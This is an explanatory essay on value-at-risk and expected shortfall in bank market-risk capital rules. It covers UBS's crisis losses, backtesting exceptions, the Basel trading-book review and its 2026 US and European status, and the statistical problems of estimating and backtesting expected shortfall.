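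UBS sold other layers to investors and kept the super-senior ones, whose low yields made them hard to sell. By the start of the crisis it held about $50 billion of them. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes how such a large position escaped attention. The securities had the top credit rating, AAA, and the bank gave that rating too much weight in its risk figures. Staff regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", so the main internal risk reports left them out. Most of the business had no separate limit on their face value.

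Hedging hid them further because senior managers saw only net positions, and the reports counted a position as hedged even if the hedge covered just the first 2–4% of losses. UBS eventually wrote down $21.7 billion on its super-senior CDOs, or about 43% of the $50 billion. A 4% hedge on every one of them would have paid at most $2 billion.

The bank kept adding to these positions in the second quarter of 2007. At the end of May, managers in its fixed-income business still expected securitisation to grow enough to need much higher VaR limits.

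UBS published an account for shareholders in April 2008, when it had reported $18.7 billion of write-downs for 2007. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank admitted that its investment bank had depended on VaR, which proved "inappropriate" for the purpose. The bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the underlying report to the regulator, with help from outside law firms and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Commission investigated separately and confirmed the causes that UBS had identified, which matters because a bank might well prefer to blame its models rather than its managers. By then, total write-downs had reached $42.8 billion.

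UBS also stopped including its US mortgage exposures in daily VaR. According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank said VaR was neither an adequate measure of risk for such illiquid positions nor a suitable tool for controlling it.

### Exceptions, losses and capital

The backtests eventually registered the crisis. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, gives the number of exceptions at five banks in the third quarter of 2007. The last column shows how many exceptions a correct model should produce in a quarter.

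| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

UBS had enough exceptions in one quarter to put it in the red zone for the year. A correct model would almost never produce ten exceptions in a quarter, as at Bear Stearns, but it would produce five or more, as at Goldman, in about one quarter in five. Lehman had exactly the expected number and went bankrupt a year later. This fits the finding in *Exceptions to the rule*, also in Risk, that exceptions did not predict which banks would fail or get into distress.

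The exceptions at UBS were its first since 1998. From 1999 to 2006, a correct 99% model should have produced about 20. The bank's VaR seems to have been too high for its ordinary trading in calm years, and then much too low in the crisis. Banks sometimes included fees in the trading revenue they compared with VaR, which may have hidden some exceptions. A test that penalises only too many exceptions gives no warning when there are too few. Even the penalty for reaching the red zone was small, because raising the multiplier from three to four adds only a third to the capital requirement. Supervisors could also make a bank fix its model, but by the time the exceptions appeared, the bank already owned the securities.

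Banks held very little capital. *The Turner Review*, the UK financial regulator's 2009 report on the crisis, gives figures for four unnamed banks in 2007.

| Bank | Market-risk capital as a share of trading assets | Trading assets as a share of all assets | Market-risk capital as a share of all required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 34% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 28% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 57% | 4% |
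| 4 | 1.1% | 27% | 7% |

At the third bank, a 0.1% fall in the value of the trading assets would have used up all the capital required for market risk. Some low figures are reasonable, since many positions in a trading book offset each other. But the review found that banks' assets had grown quickly relative to their equity, while VaR relative to equity had not risen.

Schoolman (2009), in *Risk Disclosures and the Credit Crisis*, compared banks' write-downs up to mid-2009 with their average daily VaR in 2008. The write-downs were 44 times VaR at Goldman Sachs, 204 times at JP Morgan and 376 times at Citigroup. Under the 1996 rule, the basic capital requirement for market risk was about 9.5 times a one-day 99% VaR, or about 13 times a one-day 95% VaR if losses are normally distributed. The comparison somewhat overstates how far VaR fell short, because write-downs can include loans and other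 assets outside the trading book, which market-risk capital was never meant to cover. However, Campbell reports in *The risk of value-at-risk* that VaR at most large banks rose sharply during 2008, so the multiples would probably have been larger against the VaR of early 2007.

### Calm data

Many banks estimated VaR from only about 12 months of prices. *The Turner Review* argues that this made the figures fall in quiet periods, which encouraged banks to take larger positions. VaR was low in spring 2007, when the danger to the whole system was high.

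Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, called the underlying problem "disaster myopia", the tendency to underestimate rare events as they recede into the past. He compared the standard deviation of annual UK economic growth in the decade before the crisis, 0.6 percentage points, with the figure since 1857, 2.7 percentage points. A bank that based its one-in-25-year stress scenario on the previous 25 years would have used a 1.4% fall in output, while the longer record gives an average fall of 3.8%.

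His table shows a different pattern for UK share prices, whose monthly changes had the same standard deviation, 4.1%, in the calm decade as over the whole period since 1693. But their kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was 16 times higher over the longer period. So a bank that assumed a normal distribution and fitted its standard deviation to three centuries of share prices would have calculated almost the same VaR as one that used only the calm decade.

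Haldane also calculated 90% VaRs from the share returns of large UK banks. Adding the crisis to the data raised these VaRs by almost 60% on average. Increasing the four banks' capital by the same proportion would only take it from between 0.1% and 1.1% of trading assets to between 0.2% and 1.8%. The comparison is rough because the VaRs come from the banks' share prices, not their trading books. *The Turner Review* concluded that even ten years of data would probably not have revealed the scale of the risks, and some of the new securities had no long record.

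### Missing risks and slow markets

The more basic problem at UBS was that its models left out the ways the securities could lose money. They treated a AAA-rated CDO much like other AAA-rated debt. But a company's bond and a super-senior CDO with the same rating behave differently in a housing slump, because losses can quickly wipe out the CDO's lower layers. The bank's systems also held too little information about the underlying mortgages, such as the year lenders made them.

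The hedges had a similar weakness. UBS bought protection from specialist insurers without allowing for wrong-way risk, the danger that an insurer would default just as the CDOs it had insured lost value.

The ten-day horizon assumed that a bank could sell or hedge its positions within ten days. The Basel Committee acknowledged in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) that the crisis had proved this false. Staff on UBS's CDO desk had believed they could sell their $50 billion of securities at short notice or hedge them further. The unit that managed the bank's spare cash held securities it expected to be able to sell within a month, and UBS wrote down $1.99 billion on them.

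If selling takes a year of 250 trading days instead of ten, the square-root rule makes VaR five times as large, a much bigger correction than Haldane's 60%. Even that correction is too small if many banks hold similar securities and need to sell at the same time, because each sale lowers the price for the others. Some economists had warned about this danger before the crisis. When Haldane recalculated the UK banks' VaRs assuming other banks were also in trouble, the median VaR rose by about 40%.

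### Incentives

A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the UK regulator asked bankers why their stress tests were so mild. Haldane recalls one banker replying that nobody had any reason to run a severe test, because if such a shock happened, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers at UBS had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn higher bonuses, or that risk controllers had ignored dangers they recognised. Most of them seem to have believed that the positions were safe. Incentives could still have played a part, since people who profit from a low risk figure have little reason to check it, even if they believe it. UBS had dismissed harsher assumptions for its risk models as unrealistic. It also lent cheaply to its trading businesses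 on the same terms whatever they bought, so even low-yielding CDOs could make a profit if a desk held enough of them.

The rule also gave banks an incentive to hold complex credit products in the trading book, where they needed less capital than among ordinary loans. *The Turner Review* found that banks had moved towards doing so.

These explanations overlap, but the risks missing from the model seem to matter most for UBS's super-senior positions. More data, a longer horizon or a higher multiplier can increase a VaR that is too low, but they don't help if the model assigns the position no risk.

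### Would expected shortfall have required enough capital?

A direct test would be to recalculate each bank's capital requirement with ES, using the positions and price scenarios it had in mid-2007. Outsiders don't have that information, but we can estimate how much switching to ES would have mattered.

With normally distributed losses, the 99% ES is 2.67 standard deviations, about 15% more than the 99% VaR. The 97.5% ES that the Basel Committee proposed in 2013 is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR it was meant to replace. With the heavy-tailed loss from earlier, the 99% ES is 50% higher than the 99% VaR.

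If a bank's market-risk capital was 0.4% of its trading assets, as at the first two banks in *The Turner Review*, and the whole requirement came from VaR, the separate corrections would have had roughly these effects.

| Change to the calculation | Capital as a share of trading assets |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 99% ES, normal losses | 0.46% |
| 99% ES, heavy-tailed losses | 0.6% |
| Data that include the crisis | 0.64% |
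| A year to sell instead of ten days | 2% |

ES would have made more difference for positions with a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a bank's model had recognised that a super-senior position of 100 might lose 43 within ten days, with probability $p$, and would otherwise lose nothing. As long as $p$ is below 1%, the 99% VaR is 0, while the 99% ES is

$$\frac{p \times 43}{0.01}$$

If the bank expected such a collapse once in 400 years, $p$ would be one in 10,000. ES would then be 0.43, and a multiplier of three would raise the requirement to about 1.3. With that multiplier, the requirement would reach the full 43 only if the bank expected a collapse about once every 12 years. A bank that believed this would be unlikely to have bought the securities for their low yield.

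ES is the better measure here because it reflects a danger that VaR does not measure, but the requirement still depends on the probability the bank puts into the model. If UBS's model showed no loss on these positions in any scenario, ES would also have been zero.

A bank that used past prices directly would have had a similar problem. ES calculated this way cannot exceed the largest loss in the data. If the position had never lost more than 0.2 over any ten days in the record, its ES would be at most 0.2, and its capital requirement at most 0.6.

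*WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of quantitative finance, describes much of the criticism of VaR and similar methods as aimed at their assumptions, such as that losses are normally distributed and that market behaviour stays the same over time. A bank can make the same assumptions when it calculates ES. Grody, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Basel Committee's fundamental review of the trading book*, doubted that it was wise to add ES to a system that had shown such serious flaws, and argued that accounting should replace financial models as the basis for capital requirements.

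Besides relying on ES, the Basel Committee planned in its 2013 proposals to stop banks from using their own models to set capital for securitised products, because it doubted that the models could capture the risks.

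## What did regulators put in place of value-at-risk?

Regulators first added to VaR and only later proposed to replace it. In July 2009, the Basel Committee issued Basel 2.5, which required banks to calculate a stressed VaR as well as the usual VaR based on recent prices. Stressed VaR applied prices from a twelve-month crisis period, such as 2007–08, to the bank's current positions. The capital requirement included both figures, each multiplied by at least three. With the minimum multipliers, the basic requirement for a bank with a ten-day VaR of 10 and a stressed VaR of 25 rose from 30 to 105. Basel 2.5 also added a separate charge for defaults and downgrades.

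Stressed VaR addressed the reliance on data from calm markets, but it kept the ten-day horizon and still ignored the size of losses beyond the 99% level. In May 2012, the Basel Committee began the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) with a paper that proposed replacing VaR with ES, calibrated to a period of stress as in Basel 2.5. The paper also proposed stricter approval of banks' models, limits on the benefit they could claim from diversification, and a new standard formula that every bank would have to calculate. The Committee added detail in a second paper in 2013, after investigating why banks' market-risk figures varied so much.

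The Committee adopted a standard in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. It estimated that the first version would have raised market-risk capital by about 40% on average compared with Basel 2.5, and the revised version by about 22%.

### Why 97.5%?

The Committee wanted ES to capture roughly as much risk as the 99% VaR it replaced. If losses are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, we can calculate ES by averaging the loss over the tail. With $\phi$ for the normal density and $z$ for the VaR,

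$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_z^\infty x\,\phi(x)\,dx = \frac{\phi(z)}{\alpha}$$

At the 97.5% level, $\alpha$ is 0.025, $z$ is 1.960 and $\phi(z)$ is 0.0584, so ES is 2.338. The 99% VaR is 2.326. A bank with normally distributed losses could therefore switch from 99% VaR to 97.5% ES with almost no change in its capital. Other loss distributions give different results.

| Loss | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
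|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation of 1 | 2.326 | 2.338 |
| Heavy-tailed, exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ | 4.64 | 5.13 |
| Loan of 100 with a 0.5% chance of default | 0 | 20 |
| Loan of 100 with a 1.5% chance of default | 100 | 60 |

The new measure is lower than the old one in the last row because it averages over a tail two and a half times as large, and the loan repays in part of that tail.

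The last two rows illustrate the measures, not how the rules treat loans and bonds. The 2019 standard has a separate charge for defaults, which banks with approved models calculate as a 99.9% VaR over one year. The rules therefore still use VaR for lumpy losses, where it works worst. A single bond with a default probability below 0.1% a year still has a VaR of 0. The standard does bar banks from using their own models for securitised products, such as the ones that ruined UBS's results.

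### Building the capital number

Suppose a bank holds shares in large companies and some complex credit products. Calculated from last year's calm prices, its ten-day 99% VaR is 8 for the shares, 6 for the credit products and 10 for both together, as it would be if the two losses were independent and normally distributed. Switching to 97.5% ES raises the total to 10.05.

The bank must then find the stress period, which is the twelve-month window since 2007 that would give its current positions the largest ES. If prices moved 2.5 times as much in that window, ES rises to 25.1. In terms of scenario sets, each window supplies a probability model, and the bank takes the worst ES over all of them. This measure is coherent, but it leaves out any kind of crisis that has not happened since 2007.

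Many products also lack prices going back that far. The bank may calculate the stressed figure using only those risk factors (the market prices and rates that drive the value of its positions) that have a long history. It then scales the result up. For example, if today's ES is 12 with all the factors and 10 with the reduced set, it multiplies the stressed figure by 1.2. This assumes that the missing factors will add no more risk in a crisis, relative to the others, than they do today. The assumption will probably fail for new products that have only traded in calm markets.

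Liquidity horizons replace the assumption that a bank can sell or hedge everything within ten days. The 2019 standard gives each type of risk factor a horizon of 10, 20, 40, 60 or 120 days. Prices of large companies' shares get 10 days, the extra yield on risky corporate bonds gets 60, and the most complex credit products get 120. Let $h_1, \dots, h_5$ be these horizons, with $h_0 = 0$, and let $\mathrm{ES}_j$ be the ten-day ES when only the factors with a horizon of at least $h_j$ can move. The combined figure is

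$$\mathrm{ES} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{5} \left(\mathrm{ES}_j \sqrt{\frac{h_j - h_{j-1}}{10}}\right)^2}$$

For our bank, $\mathrm{ES}_1$ is 25.1. The other four terms use only the credit products, whose ES is 15.1, and the total is 56.0. The square roots assume that losses in successive ten-day periods are independent, so a position with a 120-day horizon needs about 3.5 times its ten-day ES. If a wave of forced selling pushed the price down by the same amount in every period, the factor would be 12.

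The figure of 56.0 includes the full benefit of diversification between shares and credit, but the standard allows only half of that benefit. Taken separately, with their own horizons, the shares need 20.1 and the credit products 52.2, a total of 72.3. The bank averages 72.3 and 56.0 to get 64.1. In effect, half of the requirement is based on a single worst model for the whole portfolio, and half on a separate worst model for each asset class. The bank then applies a multiplier of at least 1.5, half the old minimum.

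The last step concerns non-modellable risk factors, those with too few real prices to support a model. To count as modellable, a factor needs at least 100 observed prices in a year, or at least 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. For each factor that fails, the bank calculates the loss $S_i$ in a stress scenario. Except for risks specific to a single company, it combines these losses as

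$$\sqrt{\left(\rho \sum_i S_i\right)^2 + (1-\rho^2)\sum_i S_i^2}$$

with $\rho = 0.6$. If the bank has ten such factors with a stress loss of 1 each, the add-on is 6.5.

| Step | Running total | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR, recent prices | 10.0 | |
| 97.5% ES | 10.05 | The measure |
| Stress period | 25.1 | Calm data |
| Liquidity horizons | 56.0 | Time needed to sell |
| Half the benefit of diversification | 64.1 | Dependence between asset classes |
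| Multiplier of 1.5 | 96.2 | Unspecified model error |
| Non-modellable risk factors | 102.7 | Missing data |

Only the second row changes the risk measure. The later steps correct errors in the model and account for nearly all of the increase. If the Committee had kept 99% VaR and adopted everything else, the bank would need 102.2 instead of 102.7. With the heavy-tailed loss from the earlier table, the switch to ES would add about 11% at its step, still far less than the stress period or the liquidity horizons add.

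The total is also close to the 105 that the bank needed under Basel 2.5, excluding default charges. The new rules mainly change which positions need the capital. A bank with the same VaR of 10 but only shares would need 37.7, and one with only the complex credit products would need about 130, before any add-on for missing data. Under Basel 2.5, both would have needed 105.

### Checking each desk's model

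Regulators used to approve one model for a whole bank. Under the new framework, each trading desk has to qualify separately, and a desk that fails must use the standard formula. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's memo on the proposed US version, describes two quarterly tests.

The first is a backtest, which still uses VaR, partly because ES is harder to backtest. Under the 2019 standard, a desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A correct model should have about 2.5 and 6 exceptions, respectively. These limits are lenient. A model whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 4% of days, four times the intended rate, would stay within the 12-exception limit in about four years out of five.

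The second is the profit-and-loss attribution test. The desk's risk model is usually simpler than the pricing model the bank uses for its accounts. The test compares the daily profits and losses that the two models produce for the same positions. A large gap suggests that the risk model omits a risk factor or uses a harmful shortcut. The test is the framework's most direct check for the kind of omission that hurt UBS, and it doesn't require waiting for a large loss. But it can only find differences between the two models, so the desk passes if both treat a super-senior CDO like any other AAA-rated debt.

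The 2019 standard uses the Spearman correlation to check whether the models rank the days in the same order, from worst to best, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to check whether their profits and losses have similar distributions over the year. The US proposal drops the Spearman correlation, according to another law firm's memo, Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). The remaining test can miss a risk model that has the sign of a position wrong and so shows a gain whenever the desk makes a loss. If gains and losses are symmetric, the two distributions are identical and the desk passes. The desk's own ES would also be right, but the firm-wide model would count the position as a hedge for other desks when it actually adds to their losses.

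Under the 2019 standard, a desk with a middling attribution result goes into an "amber zone", and the bank adds a surcharge to its capital requirement. The surcharge is half of the capital the bank saves by using its own models instead of the standard formula, multiplied by the amber desks' share of capital under that formula. If the requirement is 150 under the standard formula and 100 under the bank's models, and the amber share is 40%, the surcharge is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 50 = 10$. According to Simpson Thacher, poor attribution results would have no automatic consequences for the first three years under the US proposal, while a failed backtest would disqualify a desk immediately.

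The framework also makes it harder for banks to choose whichever set of rules requires less capital, as they did before the crisis with complex credit products. The US proposal lists types of instrument that must go in the trading book and makes it very difficult to reclassify an instrument later. If reclassifying lowered the capital requirement, the bank would have to hold the difference as extra capital.

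### A formula that assumes the worst correlation

The standard formula uses risk weights and correlations that supervisors set, instead of a bank's own estimates of probabilities. The bank calculates how much its positions would gain or lose if each risk factor moved and multiplies these amounts by the risk weights. It then combines the results three times, with the correlations at their normal, higher and lower values, and takes the largest total.

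Suppose two positions each have a weighted risk of 10, and the prescribed correlation is 0.5, with a higher value of 0.625 and a lower value of 0.375. If both positions lose money when prices fall, the total is 17.3 at the prescribed correlation, 18.0 at the higher one and 16.6 at the lower one, so the higher correlation is the worst. If one position hedges the other, the totals are 10.0, 8.7 and 11.2 in the same order, so the lower correlation is the worst. The formula takes the worst case over a small set of models, and which model is worst depends on the bank's positions, so a bank cannot lower its requirement by assuming that its hedges will work unusually well.

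Its disadvantage is that every bank uses the same weights. If supervisors set one too low, every bank has a reason to buy the same underpriced risk. Letting banks build their own models doesn't guarantee much variety either, as suggested by the six industry VaR methods that Danielsson and colleagues studied, which agreed with each other in calm periods.

### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, large banks still calculate VaR and stressed VaR. The agencies proposed the new framework in 2023, withdrew it after strong opposition, and issued a second version on 19 March 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the second version would replace VaR with ES in the models-based approach, add liquidity horizons and introduce a standardised approach as a "credible fallback". The market-risk rules would cover the largest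 and most international banks, and any other bank whose trading activity exceeds $5 billion or is at least 10% of its assets.

As of 6 December, there was no final rule. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The Board has scheduled it for 10 December, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. The March proposal had no effective date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without a deadline, banks' risk teams would struggle to get resources to prepare.

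The European Commission has postponed its market-risk requirements twice, from January 2025 to January 2027, because of delays in other jurisdictions. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported in May that the Commission would start work on new rules later that year so that European banks could compete on equal terms with American ones. The UK regulator set January 2027 as the start date for most of the package, and in July 2025 proposed delaying the part on banks' own models until January 2028.

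Canada and Switzerland have already applied the rules. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardised approach over their own models, though both banks thought their regulators might still follow the softer US version.

### The argument over cost

Banks argue that the new rules make trading too expensive. Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the softer rules, says the 2023 proposal threatened to push lending and market-making into less regulated private funds. According to Debevoise, critics also objected to the proposal's thin economic analysis and its overlap with the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which already require capital against trading losses. If two rules require capital against the same risk, the total may be too high even when each rule is reasonable.

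Supervisors originally argued that banks' models had missed large risks and gave inconsistent results, so the models needed stricter tests and an alternative. US supervisors now also accept much of the industry's case. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* describes the 2026 proposal as simpler and more sensitive to risk, and as a way to support both financial stability and lending.

Estimates of its effect on capital requirements depend on what we count. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports a projected increase in core capital requirements of 16% under the 2023 proposal, and of 9% for the largest banks under a 2024 revision. For the 2026 version, the agencies' figures in Debevoise show market-risk-weighted assets, the base for the capital requirement, rising about 21%, from $453 billion to $546 billion, at the nine bank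 holding companies that would have to adopt the new framework. But if we include planned changes to the stress tests and to the surcharge on the largest banks, the nine companies' total core requirement falls by 4.8%.

Debevoise lists the six main changes to the market-risk rules since 2023, and none affects ES. Several weaken the corrections for model error. One removes the Spearman correlation, and another treats certain non-modellable risk factors as uncorrelated, which means setting $\rho$ to zero in the earlier formula. The add-on for ten factors with a stress loss of 1 each then falls from 6.5 to 3.2, and for a thousand such factors it falls from about 600 to 32. Zero correlation is a fair assumption for risks specific to unrelated companies, but it is much less safe if the prices are missing for a common reason, such as a market in which nobody is trading.

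A third change, in certain circumstances, caps the capital requirement from a bank's own models at the amount given by the standard formula. There is a good reason for this: without the cap, a bank that detects an extra risk would need more capital than one that never looked. But the cap takes the smaller of two measures, which can break subadditivity even if both are coherent. Suppose a bank's model gives requirements of 10 for one position and 50 for another, the formula gives 50 and 10, and neither allows any benefit from diversification. Under the cap, each position alone needs 10, for a total of 20, but the pair held together needs 60. The cap also means that the model's risk estimate is ignored when it is higher than the formula's.

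The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which represents derivatives dealers, found that the US changes cut the capital hit from using internal models by 59% (Bautzer, 2026). It wanted further cuts, including to the default charge. Supervisors have some reason to make concessions, because a bank that finds the tests too costly can give up its models and use the formula, as Bank of Montreal and UBS did. The bank's capital requirement then no longer depends on its own estimate of ES.

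## Can a tail measure be estimated and checked?

A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% amounts to 6.25 days. To estimate 97.5% ES from a year of daily losses, a bank adds the six largest losses and a quarter of the seventh, then divides by 6.25. There is even less data for ten-day losses, because a year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, and 2.5% of 25 is less than one. Estimates of ES and tests of forecasts both have to rely on these few observations.

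### How far off is the estimate?

Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, found that ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. How much larger depends on the tail. For $n$ independent losses with density $f$ and true VaR $q$, the standard errors of the historical estimates are roughly

$$\mathrm{se}(\mathrm{VaR}) \approx \frac{1}{f(q)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{se}(\mathrm{ES}) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\max(L-q,\,0)]}{n}}$$

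The error in VaR depends on how few losses fall near $q$, and the error in ES depends on how much losses vary beyond $q$. Here are the standard errors after one year, as a share of the true value. The heavy-tailed loss is the earlier one, which exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$.

| Loss | 97.5% VaR | 97.5% ES | 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| Heavy-tailed | 13% | 27% | 21% |

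If losses are normal, replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% ES makes the estimate slightly more accurate. With the heavy tail it becomes less accurate, as *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* also concludes. At the same 97.5% level, ES needs about four times as much heavy-tailed data as VaR. Reducing its standard error to 10% would take about seven years, and by then the bank may hold different securities. These formulas are for large samples, so the figures for a single year are rough. If the chance of losing more than $x$ fell like $1/x^2$, ES would still be finite, but the variance in the second formula would be infinite.

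Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, also found that VaR had lower estimation error than ES, and they described risk forecasts from small samples as extremely uncertain.

A bank can simulate 100,000 scenarios instead, and so can a developer who trains an AI system in a simulator. This nearly removes the sampling error, but the scenarios come from the reference model, and only real losses can reveal that the model is wrong. (A bank that picks the portfolio with the lowest estimated ES will also tend to pick one whose ES it has underestimated.)

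### Should one loss be able to move the estimate?

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, looked at 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio at Société Générale. The 99% VaR was \$8.887 million and the 99% ES was \$9.291 million, so the choice of measure seems hardly to matter. But suppose someone adds one more scenario, with a loss $z$ larger than VaR. ES then changes by about

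$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{z-q}{\alpha} + q - \mathrm{ES}_\alpha\right)$$

Adding a single loss of \$20 million to the sample raises expected shortfall (ES) by about \$1.1 million, or 12%. Adding a loss of \$200 million instead roughly triples ES. Value at risk (VaR) only moves to a neighbouring loss in the sorted list, however large the new loss is.

Cont and colleagues call an estimator robust if a small change in the loss distribution changes the distribution of the estimates only slightly. They measure changes by the Lévy distance, under which moving 0.1% of the probability is a small change no matter how far it moves. They prove that robustness conflicts with subadditivity for weighted averages of VaR at different levels, a class that includes ES.

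A weighted average of quantiles is subadditive only if the weights never decrease deeper into the tail. Its historical estimator is robust only if the weights are zero at the most extreme levels. Weights that satisfy both conditions would be zero everywhere, which is impossible because they must add up to one.

Historical VaR is robust as long as the quantile is unique, and Cont and colleagues suggest this may explain why many practitioners were slow to adopt coherent measures. They also cite work that finds VaR subadditive in most practical applications, so they see little reason to give up robustness. But VaR loses this advantage if the bank estimates it by fitting a distribution. The table shows how each estimate's sensitivity grows with the size of the added loss.

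| Estimation method | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| Historical losses | bounded | linear |
| Fitted Laplace distribution | linear | linear |
| Fitted normal distribution | quadratic | quadratic |

I doubt the theorem gives a bank much guidance. The average of VaR over levels from one in a million up to 2.5% leaves out the most extreme levels, so its estimator is robust. But with 250 days of data, the largest loss gets a weight of 16%, the same as in ES to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. The two estimates are practically identical, and a single huge loss moves both by about the same amount.

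In *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012), Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle argue that the statistician Frank Hampel's classical notion of robustness is unsuitable for risk measurement, and they replace its pass-or-fail test with an index of how robust a measure is. A measure of tail risk ought to respond when a small probability moves to an enormous loss, but a measure that is robust in Hampel's sense can ignore the change. UBS's super-senior CDOs carried that kind of danger.

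The comparison reverses under the Wasserstein distance from earlier, measured in units of loss. Moving the distribution by $\delta$ changes ES by at most $\delta/\alpha$, while VaR has no such bound. If the default rate on a loan of 100 rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, the distribution moves by only 0.2, but the 95% VaR jumps from 0 to 100. A bank that estimated this VaR from 250 similar loans with a true default rate of 4.9% would be almost as likely to get 100 as 0.

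Errors in dependence can also be worse for VaR than for ES. If the borrowers in the earlier pair of loans always default together, the most dangerous case, the pair's 95% ES rises to 160, but its 95% VaR falls from 100 to 0.

### Which forecasts can a score rank?

Suppose several forecasters each state an expected loss for the loan of 100 with a 4% default rate, and we score each forecast by its squared difference from the actual loss. The average score is 400 for a forecast of 0, 384 for a forecast of 4, and 420 for a forecast of 10. The true expected loss, 4, gives the lowest average score. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives its true value a lower average score than any other forecast, for every distribution under consideration.

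VaR is elicitable when the quantile is unique. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives a suitable score for a forecast $t$, $t + \max(L - t, 0)/\alpha$, which is lowest on average when $t$ is the VaR. The lowest average score is the ES, but this doesn't give a way to score forecasts of ES.

Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009; journal version 2011) that expected shortfall (ES) is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule makes the true ES the uniquely best forecast for every distribution. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), attribute this to ES lacking convex level sets, which means that two distributions can have the same ES while a mixture of them has a different one. A forecast's average score under a mixture is the weighted average of its scores under the two parts, so a forecast that is best for both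 parts is also best for the mixture. An elicitable measure must therefore give the mixture the same value whenever it gives both parts that value.

The loan shows how ES fails. Its 95% ES is 80, and a certain loss of 80 also has an ES of 80. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two the bank holds, the bank has a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 80, so the ES is $(0.02 \times 100 + 0.03 \times 80)/0.05 = 88$. A scoring rule that favoured 80 for both the loan and the certain loss would wrongly favour 80 for the mixture too.

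Elicitability matters when a bank has to choose between models. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, point out that without it, no score lets the bank find the best of several forecasting methods by comparing their forecast errors. They prefer median shortfall, which is the median of the tail losses instead of their mean. The median of the worst 2.5% is the 98.75% VaR, so it is elicitable. But like any VaR, it ignores the losses beyond its quantile, so it is 0 for a loan with a 0.5% chance of default.

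Expectiles, another candidate, are the only law-invariant coherent measures that are elicitable. An expectile is the forecast that minimises a squared error in which losses above the forecast are penalised more heavily than losses below it. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2014) rejects expectiles because they treat a share as a partial hedge for a call option on the same share, even though both lose value when the share price falls.

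*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) offers a better solution. It shows that, under mild conditions, VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, so a score can rank forecasters who report both. The coin-toss example doesn't rule this out, because the certain loss has a VaR of 80 and the loan has a VaR of 0. But a joint score depends on both forecasts, so a model with a worse ES forecast can still rank higher if its VaR forecast is better.

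### Backtesting without a scoring rule

Many people concluded from Gneiting's result that ES could not be backtested. The mathematician Paul Embrechts argued in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* that the Basel Committee should therefore keep VaR.

Acerbi and Szekely reply that elicitability is useful for "model selection", whereas a supervisor has to decide whether one bank's model is acceptable. The standard VaR test doesn't use elicitability either, since it only counts exceptions. Acerbi and Szekely propose three tests of ES.

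The severity test takes the losses on exception days and compares their average size with the forecast ES. It ignores the number of exceptions, so the bank has to test its VaR separately. The combined test covers both number and size:

$$Z = 1 - \frac{1}{T\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{L_t\,\mathbf{1}\{L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t\}}{\mathrm{ES}_t}$$

The average of $Z$ is zero if the forecasts are right and negative if the model understates risk. Suppose a bank forecasts a 97.5% ES of 10 every day for 250 days. Six exceptions with an average loss of 10 give $Z = 1 - 60/62.5 = 0.04$. Nine exceptions with an average loss of 12 give −0.73, just below the threshold of about −0.7 for a 5% false-alarm rate. A single loss of 100, ten times the forecast ES, gives −0.6 if there are no other exceptions, so the bank passes.

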